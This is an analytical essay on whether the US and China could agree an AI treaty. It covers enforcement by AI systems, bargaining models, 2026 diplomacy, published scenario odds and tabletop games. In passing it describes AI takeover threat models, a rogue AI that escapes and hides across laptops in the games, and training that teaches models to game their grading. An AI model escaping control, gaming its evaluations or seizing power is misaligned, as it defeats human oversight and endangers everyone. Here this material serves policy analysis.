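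More chips also make leaving the treaty more tempting. A secret intelligence explosion that took a week might finish before anyone responded, which raises p. Companies would have published dangerous algorithms whose use governments had banned, and a cheater could use them immediately. As more countries acquired enough chips, each would have more rivals to fear.

How much harm a failed deal does depends on how dangerous the race would have been without it. If an intelligence explosion is almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster changes little. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, a deal that failed after ten years of building chips could leave the world much worse off than no deal.

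The AI Futures Project knew about the problem, and its main answer is the threat to destroy data centres. It would let computing grow because larger models that reason in readable words are probably easier to supervise than smaller ones that reason in a form people can't follow. Forethought agrees that this is a major advantage, but still leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories at first and improving AI slowly through better software. Governments could later allow more chips if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to destroy chips that had already been built.

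Slow progress through software has its own risks, because secret projects can get hold of algorithms much more easily than data centres, and a discovery could bring a sudden jump that no government expected. A collaborator on Plan A prefers a similar approach, in which strict limits on chips slow the whole field, and thinks it might gain 15 to 30 years. This approach would help keep a treaty stable because a country that left would have no huge stock of new machines to use.

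### AI that refuses to break the treaty

AI systems might help keep a government to a treaty even if its officials wanted to break it. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that carry out their government's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. If officials asked such an agent to plan a forbidden training run, it would refuse.

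The technique would extend the way companies already train models to follow a written set of principles. Governments would agree on a text, and the agents would interpret it under the Vienna Convention's rules or follow the rulings of a special tribunal. The state that deployed an agent would be legally responsible for what it did. The article presents this as a way for states to make promises that are carried out automatically, with less intrusive monitoring of their agents, but acknowledges that the scheme still faces serious technical, legal and political obstacles.

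Treaty-following agents would lower p if a breakout depended on them. Once AI does most AI research, a government whose agents all refused to help would have to fall back on human scientists, unless it retrained the agents or had kept a copy of an older model that obeyed every order. In those cases, the refusal would delay the breakout only until the replacement was running, unless foreign inspectors could check which models were in use. An agent that faithfully followed a treaty with an exit clause would also let its government leave lawfully. The article deals only with agents that states deploy, while private companies do most frontier research today.

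A stronger version would have AI enforce the treaty. In *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009), the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that AI might make arms control not only more necessary but also easier to enforce, if rival states could build systems that both sides trusted.

David Matolcsi goes furthest, arguing that a deal is stable only if any government that tried to leave it and switch off the AI watching its territory would fail. The major powers would have to give the AIs enough military strength that human armies could no longer defeat them. The AIs would prevent anyone from building superintelligence or other terrible weapons and stop the major powers from invading each other. They would leave other matters to national governments, and they might stand down if all the major powers agreed. The Vienna Convention similarly lets the parties end a treaty by common consent,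 but under Matolcsi's proposal no party could ignore the need for that consent.

### The price of a treaty nobody can leave

A major power can leave a treaty if it is stronger than the treaty's enforcer. An enforcer that can stop every major power from leaving is stronger than all of them, whether it is a council with an army or a network of AIs. The result is unipolarity, and the treaty has created the kind of power that many of its supporters hoped it would prevent.

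Plan A's supporters try to avoid this choice for as long as possible. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the deal creates no central planner with authority over AI worldwide. That is true during the 2030s, since each government regulates its own companies and any government could leave. Around 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten, governments hand control of their missiles to AIs they have come to trust, because the danger of broken deals and nuclear war comes from people. Matolcsi thinks the scenario skims over how all nine nuclear powers would come to accept this. He expects the coalition to disarm any that refuse, by force if necessary.

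Timing is an even harder problem. Governments would sign the treaty because nobody knows how to make powerful AI reliably do what people intend, yet they would need a powerful and reliable AI to enforce it. If they gave that AI control of their armies before it was reliable, it could carry out the takeover they feared.

Matolcsi replies that keeping the peace is a much easier job than safely building ever more capable successors. He imagines many AIs, each about as clever and well-meaning as an average AI researcher today, with checks that stop any group of them from exceeding their orders. A few years of careful testing might be enough to trust them with a narrow task, though he warns against taking that step lightly. He is probably right that the task is narrower. But an AI that can defeat every army could do great harm if it misunderstood its task even slightly, and nobody could take its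 weapons away.

Someone would also have to build the enforcer. The engineers who trained it, or a government that hid a back door in it, might end up commanding the world's strongest army. Two rivals would face the commitment problem again at the handover, when the stakes were highest. Each would want to inspect every part of the system before disarming, and would fear that the other had withheld something.

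Governments that reject such an enforcer could still agree to limits that would slow down a country that left. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited its uranium and centrifuges so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing the limits. By early 2023, an American official estimated that time at about twelve days. The limits could not keep either country in the deal, but while they held, they gave other governments months to react.

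For AI, the equivalent would be to leave a departing country with as few usable chips as possible. Scher and colleagues note that destroying existing chips would force it to rebuild an industry first, which would take a long time and be hard to hide. However, they doubt that the extra time is worth giving up the benefits of today's AI. A cap on new data centres would sacrifice fewer of those benefits but would also delay the country less. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a country that already had the chips would need at least roughly that long to start using them at a new site.

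## Would the United States and China sign?

A government has little reason to sign a treaty unless it expects to do better under it than in a race. The United States is some months ahead in AI, so it would want an agreement that keeps its lead, while China would want one that lets it catch up. Inspectors can check whether both countries are complying, but the countries would still have to agree on the terms themselves.

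### How to divide the gains from a deal

A freeze at today's level would favour the United States, which has better models and far more AI chips. A shared ceiling slightly above today's best models would favour China, whose companies would reach it a few months after American companies and draw level. Plan A would favour China even more, since it would more than double China's share of the world's AI computing power by 2040 and cut America's by more than half. An American senator might object that this rewards a rival for accepting limits.

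Chips would be hard to bargain over. China would probably ask for advanced American chips in exchange for letting inspectors in, but the United States restricts exports of those chips to stop China from catching up.

Suppose the winner of a race gets everything, worth 100, the loser gets nothing, and a disaster leaves nothing for anyone. Each government will accept a treaty only if it gets at least what it expects from racing, which is 100 times its own estimate of its chance of winning times the chance of avoiding disaster. A treaty can satisfy both governments only if these two amounts add up to 100 or less.

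| US estimate of its chance | China's estimate of its chance | Risk of disaster | US demands | China demands | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 72 | 18 | 10 |
| 80% | 40% | 10% | 72 | 36 | Nothing |
| 80% | 40% | 30% | 56 | 28 | 16 |
| 80% | 60% | 30% | 56 | 42 | 2 |

In the second row, the estimates add up to 120%, so at least one government is too confident, and no treaty can give both what they expect from racing. With those estimates, a deal becomes possible only if both governments put the risk of disaster above about 17%. An equal division fails in every row because the United States always expects more than 50 from racing. The example is crude, and a cautious government might accept less than its average result from racing to avoid the risk of losing everything.

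Better information would help, since governments that saw the same evidence about each other's AI would probably make more similar forecasts. But each government gains in negotiations by looking stronger than it is.

### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that the US try to reach AGI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Trap*, a January 2025 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that such a race would defeat its own purpose.

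The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and identify three dangers that follow. If China believes the same things, it will see an American project as a threat to its survival and may attack the project before it is finished. A system that can defeat a major power's army might also overpower its makers, who would have had little time to make it safe. If the makers did keep control, whoever commanded the system would be too strong for courts or voters to check, so winning the race could end the democracy that the United States was trying to protect.

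Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather stop if the other stopped, and races only because it fears the other won't. Even so, they may not stop. Suppose a government assigns a value of 70 to mutual restraint, 60 to winning against a rival that has stopped, 30 to a race between both, and 10 to stopping alone. It gains 10 by stopping if its rival also stops but loses 20 if its rival races, so stopping makes sense only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will stop.

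The argument is much weaker for a government that thinks its engineers can control a superintelligence. To such a government, winning looks better than any treaty, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. The argument is also weaker if AI gives a large but not decisive advantage. China would have less reason to risk a war over such an advantage, but each extra month of lead would still be worth having. The danger to democracy won't deter a leader who expects to be in command, and it is unlikely to persuade Beijing.

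Donald Trump's public statements suggest that he rejects the pessimistic half of the reasoning. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him as telling reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," while he played down the need to slow the technology. Chinese leaders may not accept the first half, that superintelligence would be decisive, which would give them less reason to make concessions to prevent it. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), China is trying to get cheap, open models adopted around the world, while American companies try to build the most advanced ones.

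### What inspectors might give away

Political scientists have long wondered why states pay for arms races when they could agree on a similar balance of power at lower cost. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle is monitoring. Inspectors have to see enough to catch a state cheating, but not so much that they help its rival win a war. Often no level of access achieves both. Coe and Vaynman examine Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. By their count, these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

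Iraq had good reason to fear inspectors. While they searched for banned weapons, they also learned about the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein, and American and British aircraft bombed some of those organisations in December 1998.

An AI inspector could do even more damage than a missile inspector, because a rival could use a leaked training method the same day, while a count of missiles doesn't help anyone build one. The leading country would therefore risk its advantage each time it let inspectors see its code, and the weaker country would have to show its rival exactly where its data centres were and how to disable them. Devices that reveal only whether a site is obeying the rules would ease the problem.

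*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argues that states struggle most to control a technology when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is used throughout the economy. Both are true of AI. Treaty supporters can reply that the most important chips are in relatively few buildings, so inspectors could leave most of the economy alone.

### Two nuclear precedents

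In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work and inspect every country, and no major power could veto punishing a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once this system was working. Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed instead that states ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out controls afterwards.

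The American plan required the Soviets to open their territory and stop their own programme while the Americans still had the bomb. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed with no way to check on anyone else. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out because the Soviets did not consent. They tested a bomb in 1949. Better terms probably would not have saved the plan, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme.

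The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded in 1968 partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could keep their large arsenals. They mainly wanted to stop other countries, such as West Germany, from getting the bomb. States without nuclear weapons got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. China had tested its first bomb in 1964 and was far behind. It denounced the treaty as discriminatory and did not join until 1992.

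Washington and Beijing might similarly find it easier to keep dangerous AI from terrorists than to limit themselves. Even that would hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese companies rely on open models to win users abroad. The two precedents also suggest that rivals bargain more easily when they are roughly equal. If so, a shrinking American lead could make a treaty easier to negotiate, though it could also make the race more dangerous.

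### What the two governments agreed in 2026

In February, 85 countries attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Reuters reported that 35 of them endorsed 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, but the United States and China declined.

Direct talks between the two went further. In September they held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it, the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reports. Both men are in charge of economic policy, so they discussed AI alongside tariffs and farm exports.

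Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that by the end of the visit the governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a name that Berkowitz (2026) attributes to the Americans in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name is less significant than it sounds.

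On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

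It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent had said Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, and the two leaders discussed AI there. But neither Bessent's account of the meeting nor the Chinese one mentions a separate round.

The accounts also differ on what the leaders agreed. Bessent said they had decided that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), says Xi called for coordination on security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports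 that nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

A promise that only one side has announced is weak, though China's silence doesn't prove that Bessent got it wrong. In November 2024, by contrast, Joe Biden and Xi both publicly affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen promise covers more but is vaguer, since an officer could arguably satisfy it by approving an AI's list of targets after a few seconds' thought.

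Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not let strong regulation hold the technology back. Three days before the meeting, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent saw no contradiction because he considered the military agreement unrelated to competition.

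Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The consultant George Chen, quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks starting with easier subjects such as farm trade could build trust. That may be sensible diplomacy, but it would leave AI limits until late in the talks.

### What China says it wants

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It opposed exclusive blocs and technological monopolies, and called for AI to stay under human control. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage. Its action plan of July 2025 gives the United Nations a central role, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation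 for AI cooperation at the same time. A Chinese standards committee's AI safety framework, updated in September 2025, lists loss of human control as a risk.

None of these documents proposes a limit on how capable AI may become. They don't rule out a limit that binds everyone equally, but a freeze that kept China in second place would contradict them.

China's reaction to Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown was an informal test of its willingness to sign a treaty. Amodei wanted to cooperate with China but also to keep American chip restrictions and slow China's progress. ABC News reports that China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-run Global Times described his ideas as a Cold War playbook. The next day, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the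 two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. China seems willing to talk about shared danger but unwilling to accept American superiority as a condition.

These are public positions, and the weaker party in a negotiation usually asks for equality. China might settle for less in private, and it might care less about equal limits if it took the lead.

### American politics

A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, or 67 votes if everyone is present. In 1999 the Senate rejected a worldwide ban on nuclear tests, with only 48 senators in favour. A president could make an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president could drop it more easily.

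The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had been the deciding issue in few races outside some local contests, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any such law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

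Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the most ambitious proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. According to Reason's report, the bill would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Critics of acting alone would say that this gives away America's main concession before China has offered anything. Supporters could point to President Richard Nixon, who renounced biological weapons in 1969 and helped make the 1972 convention possible. Critics could respond that the Soviet Union signed that convention and then broke it on a huge scale.

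Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three narrower proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

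None of the three would bind China, but they would give the United States officials who know how to test models and inspect a laboratory. It would need those officials to carry out a treaty. The SAFE AI Act would do the most to provide them, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

American voters seem more cautious than their government. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in 2025, and 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. In a 2024 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which came closer to asking about a treaty, about three-quarters supported an international agency to regulate large AI projects. People can answer such questions without giving anything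 up, and support could fall once opponents started talking about Chinese inspectors in the United States.

### Limits proposed by the companies

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

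Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published his company's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Training that rewards a model for completing tasks can make it much better at programming without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan expects that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more of this training. Paul Christiano fears that such training teaches models to game their grading.

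The exchange is useful to governments because they would face the same problem. A treaty needs a numerical limit that inspectors can check and engineers can't easily get around. Two of the leading companies favour some limit but don't yet agree on a number. An agreement among American companies would also leave out their Chinese competitors. It could show that shared limits work, or reduce the lead that Washington wants to bargain with.

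### How far talks are from a binding limit

Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military actions. A binding limit on AI would require an agreed measure of progress, a maximum level on that measure, access for inspectors and national laws binding on companies. The two governments have not announced negotiations on any of these. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement "may be near impossible". She thought the leaders only needed to create political space by admitting that AI endangered both countries, and they have roughly done so.

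Cold War negotiations moved slowly from this point. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. Kosygin couldn't see why anyone would restrict a defensive weapon, and the two countries did not sign a treaty until May 1972. At that pace, talks that began in Shenzhen would produce a limit in late 2031, about three years after Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research.

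Many supporters of a treaty expect a shock to speed up agreement. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents, but it left them free to keep building reactors. The AI break-ins of summer 2026 may have had a similar but smaller effect, since the incident channel followed within months.

Sceptics reply that a shock can also speed up a race, as Sputnik did. Leopold Aschenbrenner objects that governments will take the danger seriously only once they also see the power at stake, and this objection is harder to answer.

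Whether a shock makes the two countries more likely to sign probably depends more on its kind than its size. If an American company lost control of its system and both governments could see what had happened, Washington would have reason to doubt that winning was safe, which would make signing more likely. A Chinese model that suddenly overtook the American ones would make it less likely, as would a devastating cyberattack that each country blamed on the other, and any of these could happen first.

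Preparation would affect how much governments could agree on after a shock. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in 1958 to study how to detect nuclear tests. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened their leaders, American, British and Soviet negotiators needed only eleven days in Moscow in July 1963 to finish a partial test ban. It banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect from a distance. The negotiators left out underground tests because they still couldn't agree on inspections.

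## What would lead to each scenario, and how likely is each?

A shock can push two governments towards a treaty or speed up their race, depending on the kind of shock. Most of the other conditions can also favour more than one outcome. The table shows which form of each condition favours each outcome, including the one in which armed rivals keep each other in check.

| Condition | Treaty | Race and spread | Seizure of power | Lasting balance |
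|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Alarming, but slow enough to negotiate | Steady, with falling costs | Sudden acceleration | Slow, or equally fast everywhere |
| Size of lead | Small | Small, with many followers | Large or quickly growing | Small, and often changing hands |
| Alignment | Very hard, and leaders know it | Seems easy enough to carry on | Easy for a human ruler, hard for an AI takeover | Good enough for each power to control its own AI |
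| Attack and defence | Attack cheap enough to frighten states | Attack cheap for small groups | Leader can disarm its rivals | Retaliation remains possible |
| Verification | Easy | Difficult | Difficult, so a breakout stays hidden | Good enough to judge a rival's strength |
| Warning event | An accident both sides can see | A rival's sudden advance | None, or one the leader conceals | Crises that end without a winner |

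In the alignment row, leaders' beliefs matter as much as the facts. Governments that wrongly think they can control a superintelligence will keep racing, and an AI may take over from whoever wins.

Several of these conditions also tend to occur together. Fast progress tends to favour attack, because a defence often works only once most of society has installed it, while an attacker just needs the technology to work. Hard alignment also tends to favour attack, because it leaves defenders without AI they can rely on. Estimating the odds of each condition separately and multiplying them would therefore make some combinations look much less likely than they are.

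### The wisest strategy and the likeliest one

The researchers who divided AI strategies into cooperative development, strategic advantage and a global moratorium also worked out when they would prefer each. Their answer depends mainly on how long transformative AI takes to arrive and how hard alignment is:

| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
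| Moderately hard | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

If transformative AI is extremely close, they see a case for a moratorium even when alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse or conflict. The table is also meant for a reader who starts with no preference. Someone who expects a bid for dominance to cause a world war should still oppose such a bid, though a little less firmly when time is short and alignment is easy.

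They rank the strategies differently by how likely governments are to adopt them. Cooperative development comes first because it mostly extends existing rules. Strategic advantage comes second because it follows the pattern of earlier arms races, and the moratorium comes last. They think only the moratorium would work if time is short and alignment is very hard, but it is the strategy they least expect governments to choose. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date of 2028 for fully automated AI research would put the world in the left-hand column.

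They also considered how easily a government could change course. Cooperative development leaves both other strategies open, but a bid for dominance does not, because rivals would struggle to believe that a country that had tried to overpower them now wanted to cooperate. The researchers think a moratorium could give way to cooperative development but not to a bid for dominance. They seem too confident in ruling out the latter, since a new president could abandon a moratorium and start racing.

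### The published odds

The closest thing to a forecast of the three scenarios is the AI Futures Project's set of estimates of how likely each of its lettered plans is. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) collects these estimates from five of the project's authors. It also gives one author Eli Lifland's estimates of how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. Under "Plan C+", American regulation slows the race by at least two months without sabotage of China, while under Plan C the leading company slows down by itself.

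| Plan | Chance that it happens, five authors | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified deal | 3–15% | 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B, sabotage | 8–15% | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% |
| C+, domestic regulation | 8–25% | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C, burn the lead | 10–20% | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| D, full-speed race | 25–50% | 1 year | 25% | 10% |

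All five think Plan D is the most likely. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, gives it 50%, and the others give it between 25% and 30%. David Matolcsi summarizes the group's view as 40% for Plan B or C and 30% for Plan D. The 40% is within the range allowed by the five's estimates for B, C+ and C, and the 30% is the median of their estimates for Plan D.

Plans B, C+, C and D are races between states. Even the lowest estimates for these four add up to 51%, while the highest estimate for Plan A is 15%. But the plans describe what the American government does, and a race could still end in a war, a coup, an AI takeover or a late treaty. None of the figures gives the chance that dangerous AI spreads to small groups.

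The estimates also depend on how broadly each plan is defined. Rodriguez and Cox give a 5–20% chance of Plan A "or something like it", which covers more possible deals than Plan A alone. Kokotajlo has revised his estimate since the plan came out, according to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*.

Ryan Greenblatt, another of the five, published odds for an earlier set of plans in October 2025. In the table that Charbel Raphael reproduces, Plan A has a 5% chance, Plan D has 45%, and Plan E, in which companies make almost no effort on safety, has 15%. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Multiplying each plan's chance by its risk and adding the results gives a total takeover risk of about 38%, more than four-fifths of it from Plans D and E.

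By 2026 Greenblatt's estimate for Plan D had fallen to 28%. The new list added Plan C+, which takes some of the probability that the old list gave to other plans, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean he has become more optimistic.

The authors disagree even more about what would happen under a given plan. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* calls AI takeover arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put that risk at roughly 70%, and Greenblatt at about 20%. They worked on the same scenario with much the same evidence, so an outsider has little reason to treat any of these figures as precise.

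The group has a mixed record on details. When it graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*, it found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on the measures it could quantify. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle had grown almost exactly as predicted. But the group had expected gaps of three to nine months between the leading companies, and the real gaps were two months or less. That error matters a lot here because a company with close competitors would find it harder to seize power.

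### Why other figures don't settle it

Other well-known estimates measure different things. *Meaning in the Age of AI* reports that a 2023 survey of about 2,700 AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% and an average of 14.4% for the chance of catastrophe. The average is higher because a minority gave very high figures. On Metaculus and Manifold, forecasting platforms where members of the public predict future events, the median date for AGI was 2031 around the time *AI 2027* came out, but that forecast doesn't cover whether governments will sign a treaty before then.

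Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a chart of such estimates, warns that they differ in what they count as doom, the period they cover and the conditions they assume. Paul Christiano's "coin flip", for example, is the chance of an AI takeover within three years if companies go as fast as possible, and such a takeover might leave most people alive. Lifland's estimate of the chance of avoiding AI takeover includes futures ruled by a human dictator, which helps explain why he gives a great future a much lower chance.

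These figures mostly leave out people who reject the premise. According to Mowshowitz, the journalist Timothy Lee wrote that Plan A seemed so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. Someone with that view would say that a treaty on superintelligence and a seizure of power with its help are both unlikely, because the technology won't be powerful enough to justify either.

Detailed plans also look unlikely because they contain many steps. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* makes this point about Google's safety plan, which depends on at least eight conditions. If eight independent conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is only 43%. A treaty has the same problem, since governments have to agree on terms, find the chips and stay in the deal. Mowshowitz replies that whatever happens will also involve some unlikely events. Low odds for one treaty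 design therefore don't rule out some other binding limit.

The order of the estimates is more reliable than the exact numbers. Both governments are still racing, no binding limit is under negotiation, and the people who most want Plan A give it low odds.

### What happens in scenario games

The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 tabletop games, in which people play presidents, company heads and AIs. Most start a few months before AI research becomes fully automated and cover about a year in six or seven turns. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States and China usually race each other while the American companies race among themselves and struggle with the president for power. Other countries are slow to realize what is happening, and the public gets angry but achieves little. By the end, superintelligent AIs are usually in charge of so much that they could easily take over.

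How the AIs behave in these games depends largely on the person playing them, who decides whether they are aligned. In one game, AIs at several companies warned that they probably couldn't make the next generation safe and recommended a pause. The players running the companies told them to go faster because their competitors would not stop.

In many games, leaders let the race get out of hand and then suddenly tried to shut it down, often after an AI had escaped. They usually acted too late. Three or four games ended in much the same way, with most data centres switched off under an international agreement but the United States or China, or both, running a small secret project. The rogue AI whose escape had led to the agreement was moving between groups of laptops to avoid the police. Time ran out before the players found out who would win.

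About ten games began with an informal agreement between the two countries to try something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but some still failed. In one, governments restricted computing power without making research public, so they made little progress on alignment. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks this happened about twice. In another game the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

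The games are good at revealing sequences of events that a forecaster might miss, but they can't show how likely those sequences are. Four similar endings in 100 games don't mean a 4% chance in real life. The organisers choose the starting point, so a game that begins just before an intelligence explosion is no evidence that one is coming, and a game that begins with an agreement between the two governments can't show whether they would ever reach one. Players also face no real consequences when they gamble with the world. Kokotajlo acknowledges, too, that many games resemble *AI 2027* because the group used some of them to write it.

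### How a race can end

A race could lead to a treaty through national laws. Plan A starts with an international deal, but Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. China would have more reason to believe an American government that had already made real sacrifices. The slowdown would also begin at once, in case a breakthrough came during negotiations. He accepts that China would catch up slightly.

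Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project suggested several such rules in August 2026. One would require companies to use about 70% of their computing power to serve customers. Another would let them automate research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

A race could also become a government project. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argues that candidates competing to look tough on unpopular AI companies would promise to take them over. In the group's story for Plan B, the president merges the work of the main American laboratories into a single project under presidential control. The United States and China move from hacking to physical sabotage in the story, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing power to the AIs and escalating towards war.

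Matolcsi, who doubts that an armed balance can last, expects most long races to end in war. But a war need not produce a single winner. It might wreck both countries' ability to develop AI, or frighten the survivors into accepting the halt they had refused. One side might also win without wanting to rule the world permanently, and then the race could start again.

### How a treaty can change or fail

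If Plan A fails, Kokotajlo thinks the most likely cause is that regulators approve a dangerous system they believe is safe. He expects this risk to be greatest in the early years, when regulators have the least experience. The next most likely cause is that the deal collapses, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI. A war over Taiwan, for instance, could end the inspections. Each side would then suspect the other of racing, and might start a faster race with the chips it had added.

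A treaty could also become stricter. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks the research done under it might produce evidence that convinces leaders to shut down AI development completely. Governments would have to accept that evidence while AI was making their countries rich.

The game that ended with two rulers dividing the world shows that a treaty can keep two countries from conquering each other while a coup takes place inside each. If both new rulers benefit from the deal, neither has much reason to help the other's citizens.

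### How the spread of AI can bring new controls

One scenario from the Centre for Future Generations describes how the spread of AI might lead to tighter control. An American company releases a powerful open-weight model with safeguards that are supposed to survive further training. In December 2027 a research collective removes them, and uncensored copies spread online. Automated attacks disrupt shops, transport networks and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China then hurriedly ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

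Countries pass matching national bans rather than a treaty, and the next AI summit attracts mostly Western countries. Matching bans seem more plausible than a sudden world agreement, since each government can pass a law without trusting the others. But the bans come too late to recall the copies already online, so governments put more effort into policing and defence.

Matolcsi thinks fear of biological weapons could lead to much greater control. Defenders might propose that people live in bunkers for a while or let doctors inject them with protective nanobots. He expects American voters to ask instead why their government can't simply stop a small country such as Eritrea from making the weapons. The government might then use AI to watch everything that happens there. Extending such a system to every country would create unipolarity, even if its builders only wanted protection from small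 groups.

### A pause after somebody has won

If one country or coalition becomes able to overrule all others militarily, Matolcsi wants it to stop scaling up its AI at that point, though he would prefer countries to stop developing AI long before then. Governments usually justify racing by pointing to rivals who would overtake them, and a victor would no longer have any. The victor's AIs would keep the peace and stop anyone else from building smarter AI, while people took their time deciding what should come next.

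He uses "a long time" to mean generations. He suggests agreeing in advance that the next increase in AI capability would come after 100 years, and the first ship to settle other star systems after 200, unless 80% of the population voted against going ahead. The deadlines are meant to stop an overcautious world from delaying forever.

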